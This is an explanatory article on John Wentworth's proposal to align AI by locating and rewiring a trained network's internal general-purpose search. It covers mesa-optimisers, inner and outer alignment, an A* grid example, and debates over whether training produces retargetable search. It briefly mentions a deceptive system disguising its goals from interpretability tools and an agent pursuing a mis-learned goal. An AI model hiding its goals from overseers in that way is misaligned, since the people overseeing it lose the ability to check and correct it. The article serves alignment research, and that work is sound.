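# Retargeting a Learned General-Purpose Search Process as an Alignment Plan

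## The proposal and its two assumptions

Retargeting the search is a proposal for aligning artificial intelligence (AI), which means making an AI system pursue aims that people would endorse. It rests on a guess that training a capable AI builds a planning process somewhere inside it, which takes in a goal and works out how to reach it. If engineers could find that process, they could give it a new goal directly instead of trying to instill the goal through more training. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the idea in a short online post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He offered it as a simple baseline to compare with more elaborate plans.

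### Trained networks and the goals inside them

A neural network uses a very large collection of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose an objective, a score for how well the network does, and a learning algorithm (usually gradient descent) sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the score. The resulting network may work very well, but training doesn't explain how it works. Each input produces a pattern of numbers inside the network, and some of these patterns track things in the world. For example, a network that finds its way through mazes may hold one pattern whenever a door is in view. Researchers call such a pattern an internal representation or, more loosely, a concept. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out which patterns represent what, and which parts of a network do which job.

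The maze example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), whose vocabulary Wentworth's proposal adopts. Engineers train an agent on mazes and score it 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores, and nothing in the training signal separates the two goals. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may walk to a blue door, or it may walk just as skillfully to something red. In the second case, its skill has carried over to the new maze but its goal has not.

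The maze agent may have a goal, or it may only have habits that happen to end at doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible plans, outputs or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system does this. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because a human designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches over weights, but most image classifiers are not optimisers. If the maze agent predicts where various routes lead and picks the best by some internal standard, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the network it produces a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever happened to do well in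 training. Once training stops, the agent acts on that objective, and the engineers' score no longer influences what it does.

This can go wrong in two ways. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the network to pursue the goal it was trained on. The agent that heads for red things is an inner alignment failure. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be good to pursue. Suppose the engineers wanted the agent to leave the building but trained it to reach a door, and some of the doors open onto cupboards. An agent that learned this goal perfectly could still end up in a cupboard.

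### The assumptions and the steps

Wentworth needs two things to be true.

- **The concept.** Some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. This is the claim that very different learners form much the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. The AI therefore ends up with an internal concept for at least one suitable alignment target. His candidates are human values, corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction from people), what the user intends, and imitation of humans.
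- **The search.** The argument of Hubinger and colleagues about mesa-optimisers holds, and the system develops a general-purpose internal search process, one that can pursue a different goal when only its goal input changes.

Given both, the recipe has three steps:

1. Identify the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Identify the retargetable search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input state, so that it aims at that concept.

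In the maze, engineers would look for the pattern that stands for "door", the route planner, and the place where the planner gets its target. They would replace "red" with "door" there. The agent should then walk to the blue door, even though it never saw one in training. The procedure uses no reward, unlike the usual methods, which change a network's goal by scoring its behaviour and hoping that it learns the right one.

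The assumption about search is stronger than its source supports. A network counts as a mesa-optimiser if it searches for options that score well on some objective of its own, even if that objective is built into the search and can't be changed through an input. Wentworth needs a search that takes its goal as an input. Hubinger and colleagues also describe the conditions under which training produces any mesa-optimiser as very poorly understood. Wentworth later added a note to the top of his post saying that many readers had found parts of it very confusing, and referred them to a follow-up on general-purpose search.

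He also amended the recipe. Finding the target is probably more like composing a description in the AI's internal language than picking one item from a list of concepts. Engineers would probably have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search is only half formed, since otherwise they might face a misaligned AI before they had fixed it. Someone would also have to find out by experiment which targets are easy to express in the internal language; he guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier than "human values". He thought these details relatively straightforward. That looks optimistic for the first, which his own later work, described below, treats as the main obstacle.

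### The complaint about interpretability as an extra

The proposal began as a complaint about prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. Wentworth noticed that people presenting such schemes often describe something complicated, remark that it would work much better with better interpretability tools, and then return to the complicated scheme. One such scheme is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Wentworth's answer is that anyone who can assume great interpretability tools could use them to set the AI's goal and drop the rest of the scheme. If a tool can show that the maze agent's planner is set to "red", there is little point in finding a better way to score its walks.

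In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave two reasons for keeping the complicated schemes. First, they do not require the model to run a retargetable search, and he thought the systems that matter probably would not run one. Second, they still help somewhat when the tools are poor. If the tools could show only which neurons are active, a debater could still point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about synthesising pathogens, which would give the judge some information. Tools that weak would not help with retargeting, which requires locating two particular structures and editing one of them correctly. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these two points. His complaint does apply to schemes that tacitly assume excellent tools, but if the tools stay mediocre, Shah's argument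 is stronger.

### What Wentworth claims and what he concedes

The largest claim in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is that the plan completely eliminates the inner alignment problem. Inner alignment is a problem because training shapes a network's goal only indirectly, through rewarded behaviour. If engineers write in the goal themselves, no gap can arise between the goal the network was trained on and the goal it pursues. Readers worried that a deceptive system would try to disguise its goals from the interpretability tools. One reply was to run the tools from the start of training and catch the goal as it forms, before the system can hide anything. That fits Wentworth's remark about retargeting along the way, but eliminating the problem then depends on good timing as well as good tools.

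He also claims that the plan is simple. It has no recursion, no elaborate diagram, and no black boxes pitted against each other, so most of the ways it could fail are easy to see. The claim is fair, and the plan's simplicity explains much of the attention the post has had, because researchers can test the two assumptions separately, on small networks, without building the whole scheme.

The claim he cares about most is that the plan reduces the problem. He writes that other proposals tend to play a shell game with the hard part, moving it around without removing it, while retargeting removes one hard part outright and leaves a smaller problem. Whether that is true depends on how one counts the work of finding the concept. An AI's internal pattern for "door" might cover painted doors, trapdoors, or anything with a handle, and if an engineer writes that pattern into the planner, the agent will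 pursue whatever it covers. Instead of asking whether training instilled the right goal, the engineer has to ask whether the pattern means what they think it means. That is a better question because one can study a pattern before acting on it, but some of the old difficulty remains.

Wentworth conceded that the plan leaves outer alignment unsolved, since somebody still has to choose the target. He did not think the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because pursuing a slightly wrong target would be fatal at that level of capability. He wanted a target that would leave the AI open to correction even if it were slightly wrong. He also wanted the AI to cope well with ontology shifts, which are changes in the concepts it uses to model the world, because otherwise the target may break down as the AI learns more. He defended the plan by arguing that most rival schemes also aim only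 at moderately intelligent systems.

He also had a reply in case either assumption failed. If natural abstraction fails, interpretability may fail too, which would also hurt rival schemes that rely on it. If retargetable search does not appear, the system might not be very dangerous. The reply about search is the weaker of the two. It works only if dangerous capability requires such a search, and Shah doubted something close to this when he said the systems that matter would probably lack one. If Shah is right, the lack of a search would make the plan unworkable without making the systems less dangerous.

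### Its place in Wentworth's research

Wentworth returned to the idea in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), one of the research plans he publishes around the end of most years. He describes retargeting as one example of a wider family of strategies that directly read and write a network's internal language, and remarks that it makes some relatively strong assumptions. He guessed, with 40% confidence, that the alignment field would converge on decoding that language within a year or two.

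*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) made retargeting a step in what he called his median happy trajectory. Researchers first clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to do interpretability that works and generalises robustly. They then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target and retarget the search. He repeated this sequence almost unchanged in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), cautioning that it is a median plan among many possible ones. He compares how he chooses work to how someone might have tried to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. That person would have done well to learn to make prototypes quickly and to visualise electric fields, because those skills are useful whichever design turns out to work. He thinks the equivalent for alignment is a theory of abstraction.

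Wentworth explains most clearly in his 2023 statement why theory has to come before rewiring. An engineer trying to retarget a search with existing methods would look for simple components of a network's weights or activations and edit them. Those components tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single one responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers have guessed at the units in which a network stores its concepts instead of discovering them. Even with the right units, somebody would have to translate between the network's concepts and human ones, and check that the translation holds up in unfamiliar situations. He hopes for a theorem that shows which structures in the world any learner will pick up on and what form they take inside a network. If general-purpose search also proves to be a common product of training, he writes, such a theorem would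 remove the primary bottleneck to retargeting. If it does not, the theorem would still be useful for interpretability, but the retargeting plan has no fallback.

The theory is far from finished. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a mathematical account, called natural latents, of when a summary of a system counts as a natural abstraction, but they wrote that they did not yet know what the next advance would look like. Wentworth has also become less confident. The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), a January podcast episode, introduced him as giving better than even odds of aligning AI within 10 to 15 years. At the end of 2024 he put the probability of a good outcome below 50%, having largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared paradigm.

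### What has to be true

The two assumptions hide several separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the next. For retargeting to work as a way of aligning a capable AI:

1. Training must produce a general-purpose search, as opposed to a large stock of rules and habits that only look like planning from outside.
2. The search must come apart from its old goal. If the shortcuts that make it fast are all shortcuts to red things, a planner newly set to "door" may be too slow or clumsy to be of use.
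3. The network must contain a concept for a suitable target, or be able to express one in its internal language, and the concept must match what people mean by it. A reader of the 2025 update doubted this for human values in particular, on the ground that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind.
4. The concept must survive being aimed at. A pattern that picks out doors well enough for ordinary navigation may behave very differently once a strong search goes looking for whatever excites it most.
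5. Engineers must be able to find both structures and connect them while the system is still in a state to be corrected, and to tell afterwards whether the change took.

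## General-purpose search and what makes it retargetable

Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Much of the early argument over retargeting was about the word "search", and he gave this definition in response to doubters who used the word more narrowly. He found that many of them pictured a process that invents complete plans, checks each one and discards the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune". He agreed with them that such a process is very inefficient, which was their reason for concluding that training would not produce it.

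The definition specifies the process's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. An observer can tell whether the process works by predicting what its plan would lead to and comparing that with the goal, but the process itself may do very little of this checking.

Wentworth adds two limits. A general-purpose search need not solve every problem, or even every problem that can be stated briefly, since no practical method could. Planning is also only one part of solving problems. A capable agent must gather information, update its model of the world, carry out its plans and notice when they need revising. An AI with an excellent search could still fail because its model of the world was wrong.

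### The shopping trip

His main example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores in different places, so one will probably be near wherever the shopper is, and the choice of store can wait. Their calendar is nearly full, so they first look for a free slot, then pick a store near whatever they are doing before or after it. When they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, they move the trip to the end of the day.

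The shopper reasons about constraints, each of which rules out many trips at once, and never compares one complete trip with another. They start with the tightest constraint, time, and leave the loose one, location, for later. They think about the time and the place while ignoring the exact route and the space in the car. Finding a free slot is a subproblem they can solve without thinking about shops.

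In a comment on the post, Leon Lang doubted that this gets rid of babbling. If the shopper asks a computer for nearby stores that are open, the computer still has to go through its list of stores and reject the closed ones. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine at that scale but becomes hopeless as a problem gains dimensions, because good plans then make up a tiny fraction of the possible ones. In his view, most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones that even a crude method can handle.

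### A worked example

A small route-finding problem shows the difference in numbers. Take a grid of five columns and five rows, and write (1,4) for the square in column 1 and row 4, counting from the bottom left. An agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. A wall runs between columns 3 and 4, with a single gap in the top row. The agent starts at S and has to reach G. (N marks a goal that comes in later.)

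```
row 5    .   .   .   .   .
row 4    S   .   . | .   G
row 3    .   .   . | .   .
row 2    .   .   . | .   .
row 1    .   .   N | .   .
column   1   2   3   4   5
```

The shortest route takes six moves, because the agent has to go up to the top row, through the gap and down again. Of the 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, only six reach G. Trying sequences at random would take about 680 attempts on average.

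A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, extends a route one square at a time. It keeps a list of the squares that it could go to next and gives each one a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start to that square, and h is an estimate of the number of moves from there to the goal. A* takes the square with the lowest f, adds that square's neighbours to the list, and repeats until it takes the goal.

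The estimate h is a heuristic, a quickly computed estimate or rule for choosing which options a search looks at first. One way to get a heuristic is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints and using the solution of the easier problem as a guide. Without the wall, the number of moves from any square to G would be the number of columns plus the number of rows between them, so h = |5 − column| + |4 − row|, which is 4 at the start. Removing a wall can never make the shortest route longer, so h never overestimates the remaining moves. A* can therefore stop when it takes the goal, because no shorter route exists.

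| Square taken | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (2,4) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (3,4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (3,5) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (4,5) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (4,4) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (5,4) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The search first heads straight for G and meets the wall at (3,4). Every square left on its list now has f = 6. This version breaks ties by taking the square with the smaller h, then the one lower on the grid. So it tries (3,3), where the wall blocks it again, then goes back to (3,5) and through the gap. It has taken eight of the 25 squares.

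As a small example of retargeting, we can move the goal to N, at (3,1), by changing only the goal input. The algorithm, the map and the rule for h stay the same. The rule now gives h = |3 − column| + |1 − row|, which is 5 at the start. The wall is no longer in the way, and A* takes six squares and returns a five-move route, three down and two right.

It works because h is a rule that takes the goal as an input. If a programmer had saved the 25 values of h for G and reused them for N, the search would still find N, but it would take 21 squares instead of six. Much of the dispute over separating a search from its old goal is about whether trained networks keep the rule or only the saved values.

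The agent could also reach G from anywhere on the grid without searching, by following a table that lists one best move for each of the 25 squares. That table doesn't help the agent reach N, because following it always leads to G. A table that covers every possible goal needs 25 × 25 = 625 entries, and doubling the number of squares quadruples its size. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would need a trillion entries. Moving the gap in the wall would make many of them wrong, whereas A* would need only the new map.

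Problem relaxation also works outside mazes. The shopper first ignores every constraint except time, finds the few slots that fit, and then brings the other constraints back. Wentworth treats relaxation as proof that general recipes for making heuristics exist, so a search can be fast without new heuristics being built for every task. Lang was less sure that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since one already needs a sense of which constraints to drop. On the grid the choice is easy because the walls are the only complication. Ignoring distance and keeping the walls would also be a relaxation, but it would give no useful guidance.

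### Recursion and the outermost call

A search can also call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, and then for routes from there to Seattle. Each of these is a route-finding problem, so the same process can solve it with a different start and end. Wentworth thinks this is one reason training might favour a search that takes its goal as an input over one with a built-in goal, since the same process can then solve the whole problem and all its parts.

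On the grid, any route from S to G must pass through the gap, so the search can start one run to find a route from S to (3,5), just left of the gap, and another to find a route from (4,5), just right of the gap, to G. Each of these runs has its own goal, which lasts only as long as the larger problem requires it. The outermost call is the top-level run, and all the other runs serve its goal.

To change what the system is for, engineers should change only the outermost call. Suppose they want the agent to go to (5,1), in the bottom right corner, and they write that goal into every run of the search. The top-level run calls the search to find a route to the gap, but that call now looks for a route to (5,1) instead, which again requires a route to the gap, and so on without end. If they change only the top-level goal, the search can still set (3,5) as a subgoal, and it finds the nine-move route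 to the corner.

The outermost goal also differs in kind from the goals below it. According to *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, goals that serve a further goal come with implicit constraints about not making other such goals much harder to reach. Its example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success and has to bake a cake for a customer. Because the cake is only a means to that success, a sensible chef would not use up the eggs needed for the rest of the evening's orders. The outermost goal serves no further goal that would supply such constraints, so engineers have to include in the target everything they want the system to respect.

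Confusing the two kinds of goal can be harmful. Reward functions, the scores used to train AI systems, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment once a system optimises the reward. The result is about rewards, but engineers who wrote a useful subgoal into the outermost call would be making a similar mistake directly.

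### Shah's two architectures

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah asked what kind of system the plan assumes and described two possibilities.

In one, the AI contains a search subroutine. The rest of the system chooses subgoals, turns each one into a problem with suitable heuristics, passes it to the subroutine and acts on the answer. Shah thought that most of the alignment work would then lie in the part that chooses the subgoals, and he was unsure that retargeting would help. Engineers could cut out the subroutine and use it as a problem-solver, but they would have to supply the heuristics by hand. With luck, they might also be able to cut out the part that designs heuristics.

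In the other, the whole AI is a single search. Its weights contain a model of possible states of the world, a set of high-level actions, a way of predicting where each action leads, and a goal function. The system turns each input into a state, runs the search from there and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. This search only has one goal, so Shah saw no reason for training to keep it general. He expected training to fill it with shortcuts suited to that goal.

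Wentworth said he had roughly that subroutine in mind, with some changes. The search would not literally be A*. It would either generate its own heuristics or use a standard library of general ones, and it would do much of the subgoal selection itself, through recursion.

Shah was surprised because he had assumed that they were discussing the single search. He would not have called a system that hands changing subgoals to a subroutine a mesa-optimiser, since it has no obvious objective of its own. The confusion comes from the gap between Wentworth's assumption about search and the weaker claim of Hubinger and colleagues. Shah also pointed out that some part of the system must be deciding what to search for. He asked whether the plan was to replace that part with a fixed concept such as human values and, if that would do no damage, why training had not already put a fixed concept of reward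 there.

Wentworth replied that the search needs a goal input because it calls itself on subproblems, and that the plan sets this input only for the outermost call. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He was still unsure where the system's concepts would sit in such a design, and he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

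The plan therefore needs a subroutine architecture in which the search calls itself and the overall goal enters through the same input as the subgoals. In his reply, Wentworth explains why a goal input would exist, but does not show that the overall goal passes through it. Training might scatter the overall goal across whatever part of the network starts the search, and use the goal input only for subproblems. Engineers could then give the search any goal, but would have no single place to set the overall goal of the system. If the overall goal does pass through that input, a fixed concept of reward would cause no trouble, since engineers could overwrite it.

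### Hard cases

Taking a goal as input does not by itself make a system a general-purpose search. Turning a thermostat's dial from 18 degrees to 21 retargets it, but the only goals it can take are temperatures, and it returns "heat on" or "heat off" instead of a plan.

A chess policy network looks at a board and picks a move in a single pass through its layers, without the separate look-ahead that many chess programs add. It may play very well, but it isn't retargetable, because its goal is in its weights and it has no input for asking it to play for a draw. The layers might still carry out some look-ahead internally, which would make the network a small version of Shah's single search, but it would still have one fixed goal.

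A goal-conditioned policy is harder to classify. It is a network that takes in a situation and a goal and returns the next action, and researchers train it on many different goals. The table with 625 entries is a very simple example. Such a policy is retargetable across the goals it was trained on, and from the outside it may look just like a search. But it may be relying entirely on amortised computation, which means using patterns stored during training instead of working out each answer afresh. Researchers can test this by giving it a goal unlike any it was trained on. The retargeting plan would also give it such a goal, because ordinary training does not pass "human values" to a network as a goal. A network that has only stored answers would have none for that goal.

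Wentworth's definition does not fully settle such cases. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on his post, thought it might include solving a least-squares problem, such as fitting a line to data, by inverting a matrix. That method accepts a wide family of problems and returns the best answer without considering any alternative. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that make proposals and weigh them. Another commenter, TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" instead. Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*, which do not look like babble and prune either. According to *Searching for Search*, researchers have clear examples of search but no good account of the wider class they belong to.

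The loose definition does little harm to the retargeting plan itself, because it doesn't much matter whether a system weighs alternatives if it accepts new goals and plans well for them. The looseness is a bigger problem for finding the search inside a network. Researchers can use a definition based on inputs and outputs to test a candidate part, but it gives them little help in recognising that part among millions of numbers.

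### Could someone retarget a person?

Wentworth's post opens with his main example, a person named Benito, whose work over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for an online forum and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of these things only once and, by Wentworth's account, did them decently, so he cannot have been relying on a practised routine for each. People seem to have a general ability to work out how to reach a goal that someone else gives them.

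Shah asked whether engineers could easily retarget an adult human if they understood the brain well enough and could edit it directly. He expected not, because he thinks people are tuned to the things they have practised and search plays a limited part in what they do. Wentworth expected that they basically could, though the result would be very different from a normal person, because someone whose search was wired to a single target would pursue it and its subgoals single-mindedly.

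He also conceded that most people spend most of their time acting "out of cache", meaning from ready-made answers, and that when pressed they are not sure what to aim their search at. If so, changing the search's goal would leave much of a person's behaviour as it was, at least until the new goal began to override old habits. This is closer to Shah's picture than Wentworth's "yes" suggests.

Benito's jobs are good evidence that human planning accepts a wide range of goals, but weaker evidence for an outermost call that engineers could rewrite. An employee who agrees to find housing for 13 people has taken on a subgoal, which they pursue because they want to keep the job or care about the project. They would probably refuse if it required evicting a neighbour. The instruction changed what they were planning for that week but not their reasons for working. To settle the disagreement, someone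 would have to find where a person's overall aims enter their planning, if they enter at any one place, and neither Shah nor Wentworth claimed to know where that is.

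## Whether training produces a general search module

A programmer wrote the A* planner in the grid example. The retargeting plan needs gradient descent to build something similar unaided. The argument that it might do so comes from Hubinger and colleagues. Wentworth restated and extended it in 2022, in the post that defines general-purpose search. It has three premises:

1. Training favours compact solutions, meaning solutions that depend on few of the network's weights.
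2. When the training tasks vary a lot, a procedure that works out each answer is more compact than a store of ready-made answers.
3. Planning involves solving smaller planning problems, so the most compact planner accepts many goals and can call itself.

The first two premises, if true, give a network that searches. Wentworth needs the third to get a search whose goal engineers can change.

### Compactness

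Learning algorithms tend to settle on simple solutions, and Hubinger and colleagues list several causes. Engineers may penalise complexity directly or make parts of a network share weights. Networks also tend to fit simple functions to data even without a complexity penalty. And because a network has a limited size, a skill that takes up less of it leaves more room for others.

Wentworth's argument is based on the volume that solutions occupy in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. If a solution works whenever 100 particular weights are right to one part in ten, whatever the other weights are, it fills 1 part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the space. A solution that needs 120 weights to be right fills 1 part in 10¹²⁰, so the first is 10²⁰ times as large. If training starts from a random point and stops at the first good solution it reaches, it will almost certainly stop in the larger region. Wentworth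 regards this as the main explanation of why networks with far more weights than they need can still generalize to new examples.

Hubinger and colleagues use a single maze to show why search might be compact. Storing a route through it as a list of turns takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 bytes, if the route has 10,000 junctions with two exits at each. A routine that finds a path through any maze takes a few hundred bytes. So a learner with a strong bias toward short programs might learn the general routine after training on only one maze.

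This works because mazes have a structure that a short routine can exploit. Random labels have no such structure, so a network that has to memorise them can't use a compact rule instead. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough for a few fixed rules to play it perfectly, so search is unnecessary. For tasks between these extremes, the argument is a conjecture. One participant in the 2022 debate found it intuitive but knew of no explicit evidence that a search with a simple objective takes up less of a network than a collection of rules.

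### Variety

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of the second premise. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions). Performing well in a given situation takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network for that situation, or the network can supply them by searching when the situation arises.

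Suppose the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a search that can supply x bits in any situation costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, subject to f(x) being no more than P. The search term x is not divided by N, because the network can direct its whole search at whatever situation it is in.

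Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. This illustration uses P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so a stronger search takes disproportionately more optimization power to build.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits from tuning, per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
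| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when a network faces one situation or ten. When it faces a thousand, search supplies all the bits, and a network that relied on tuning alone would have a tenth as many. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution, which has to spread its tuning over a huge range of circumstances. The fixed responses of plants are therefore simple, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot.

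Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that the situations have nothing in common. In practice, a rule that helps in one maze usually helps in others, so tuning is more effective than the model implies. The model also sets no limit on how much searching a network can do at run time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that there must be one.

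The model also falls short as evidence for retargeting, because it varies the situations an agent faces but not the agent's goals. An agent trained on a million mazes, where it always has to reach the door, would benefit from planning but would have no use for a goal input, because its goal never changes. The model therefore supports Shah's single search, with one objective in its weights, as much as it supports Wentworth's search subroutine.

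### Recursion

Wentworth's third premise fills this gap. Even if engineers reward only one goal, a planner that breaks problems into subproblems keeps producing new goals. If the goal "door" were built into the planner, the network would need separate machinery for every subproblem, which would take up more of its weights than one planner with a goal input.

This is a good reason to expect some kind of goal input, but a weaker reason to expect that input to accept a wide range of goals. If every subproblem in training is a place to reach, the input may accept only places, in which case an engineer could not use it to specify "what the user intends". Wentworth's argument works only if the subproblems are varied enough that the input can accept the target engineers want to use. This is plausible for a system that trains on a wide range of real work, and he guesses that such a system would have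 few planning routines, probably just one. His argument also assumes an architecture that can express such a routine and an environment that varies enough.

### Shah's doubts

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah gave two reasons for expecting the premise about search to fail. The first was that it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Researchers know little about the structure of intelligence, so he starts by giving any such claim a low probability, and the arguments for this one seemed too weak to raise it much.

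The claim that capable systems can work out plans for new goals is modest, and people are an example of such systems. The retargeting plan also requires that the system reuse one planning routine across tasks, and that its overall goal enter through an input engineers can find. Each added requirement makes the claim less likely to be true, and the compactness argument is relevant to only some of them.

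Another participant replied that hard problems give a reason to expect general planning. When there are many possible actions and few examples to learn from, an agent has to explore deliberately. Planning that breaks problems into parts looks like a good way to do that, and possibly the only way, though the commenter called this part of the argument shaky. The argument does at least explain why stored experience might not be enough for the problems where people most want help from AI.

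Shah's second reason was that searching takes a lot of computation at run time. Training strongly favors computational efficiency, and a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work has gone into producing good candidates, and changing the goal used to choose among them might not change much.

Simple statistics support him. If the quality of candidate plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. Considering ten thousand times as many candidates therefore less than doubles the gain, whereas a better source of candidates shifts the whole curve upward.

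Wentworth answered that this problem applies to brute-force search but not to methods like A*, which can get their heuristics from problem relaxation. Shah said he had meant to include A*, and that its heuristics would have to change along with the goal, which the next section discusses. He later agreed that his point about computation does not clearly apply to a search that calls itself on subproblems. His original objection is therefore too strong, but a constraint remains because even an efficient search uses computation that the network could have used for something else.

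### Short programs and fixed budgets

Ivan Vendrov develops that constraint in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He thinks the compactness argument confuses two kinds of simplicity. Programmers usually look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and if running time doesn't matter, that program is usually a search. An extreme example is bogosort, a very short but extremely slow program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

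Gradient descent adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer with a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov's example is 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would use computation and memory that could otherwise go to a better set of direct rules, and he doubts that gradient descent is biased toward short descriptions strongly enough, if at all, to make up for that.

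A program can contain a loop once and run it a thousand times. A plain feed-forward network passes information through each layer only once, so each round of the loop needs its own copy of the machinery in a later layer. Twenty rounds of search take roughly twenty times the weights of one round, so a search that can be written as a short program may still need a large network.

Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether gradient descent prefers functions with short descriptions. One side argued that it finds functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that these can still have long descriptions. The other side relied on Wentworth's volume argument, that simple behaviours fill more of the space of weights. As a test case, they considered a network made of a single square table of numbers. Almost every such table has no description shorter than itself, and the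 simpler ones are so rare that a random start practically never lands on one. The volume argument therefore needs extra assumptions about how weights map to behaviour, and nobody in the exchange supplied them.

Vendrov limits his conclusion in several ways. He thinks networks may well learn to search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, because search has no shortcuts to compete with there. Evolution may also have favoured search in humans because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, and today's networks have no such bottleneck. His claim is also about search in a narrow sense, meaning a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. He describes human problem-solvers as "not very search-like" because they may weigh a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest.

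Wentworth's main example of general-purpose search is people, so part of the dispute is about what "search" means. He replied that general-purpose heuristics and the recursive structure of planning make search take less computation than Vendrov assumed. They still disagree about whether one pass through a network allows enough computation for human-like planning. Vendrov cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as evidence that a system can be superhuman in a complex strategic domain while very probably not weighing many possibilities before it acts.

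### Stored answers

Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out its answer when the problem arrives. For example, a chess program that explores a tree of possible moves builds a new tree for every move and can look deeper with more time. An amortised optimiser uses what it has learned from many problems and their solutions. The term comes from accounting, and here it means that the computation used for learning is spread over every later use. According to *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, amortised methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

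Direct and amortised optimisers also fail differently. Given only the rules of chess and enormous computing power, a tree search can play arbitrarily well, while an amortised player has to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best move, and the amortised one would find the best prediction of what its training data implies about the move. The amortised optimiser's behaviour therefore stays close to its training data. Millidge considers this safer because sudden jumps in ability are less likely. It is a drawback for retargeting, however, because the engineers' goal would be unfamiliar to the optimiser.

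Millidge's best guess, which he holds with a lot of uncertainty, is that advanced AI will be mostly amortised but will also do some search. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo combine the two, using a trained network to suggest promising moves and judge positions within a tree search. People also combine them, planning mainly when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

He asks whether a network trained as an amortised optimiser might end up containing a direct one, because working the problem out is sometimes the best way to predict the answer. He thinks current architectures make that difficult within a single pass, since tree search needs repetition and branching and the pass has a fixed length. But he notes that language models can learn to solve new linear regression problems, which may mean they run an iterative algorithm internally. A search could also spread over many passes,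 with each leaving information for the next. Language models already work this way when they write out intermediate steps, which a section below covers.

### Many small rules

The second premise compares a search with a store of answers, but a network could also learn reusable rules that combine in different ways. For the maze agent, the rules might be to turn away from dead ends, follow long corridors and keep to one side of a loop. A few dozen might cover most mazes, and none requires a representation of the whole route. One critic of Wentworth thought that training ends up in broad regions of weight space, which correspond to varied bundles of such rules that score about equally well.

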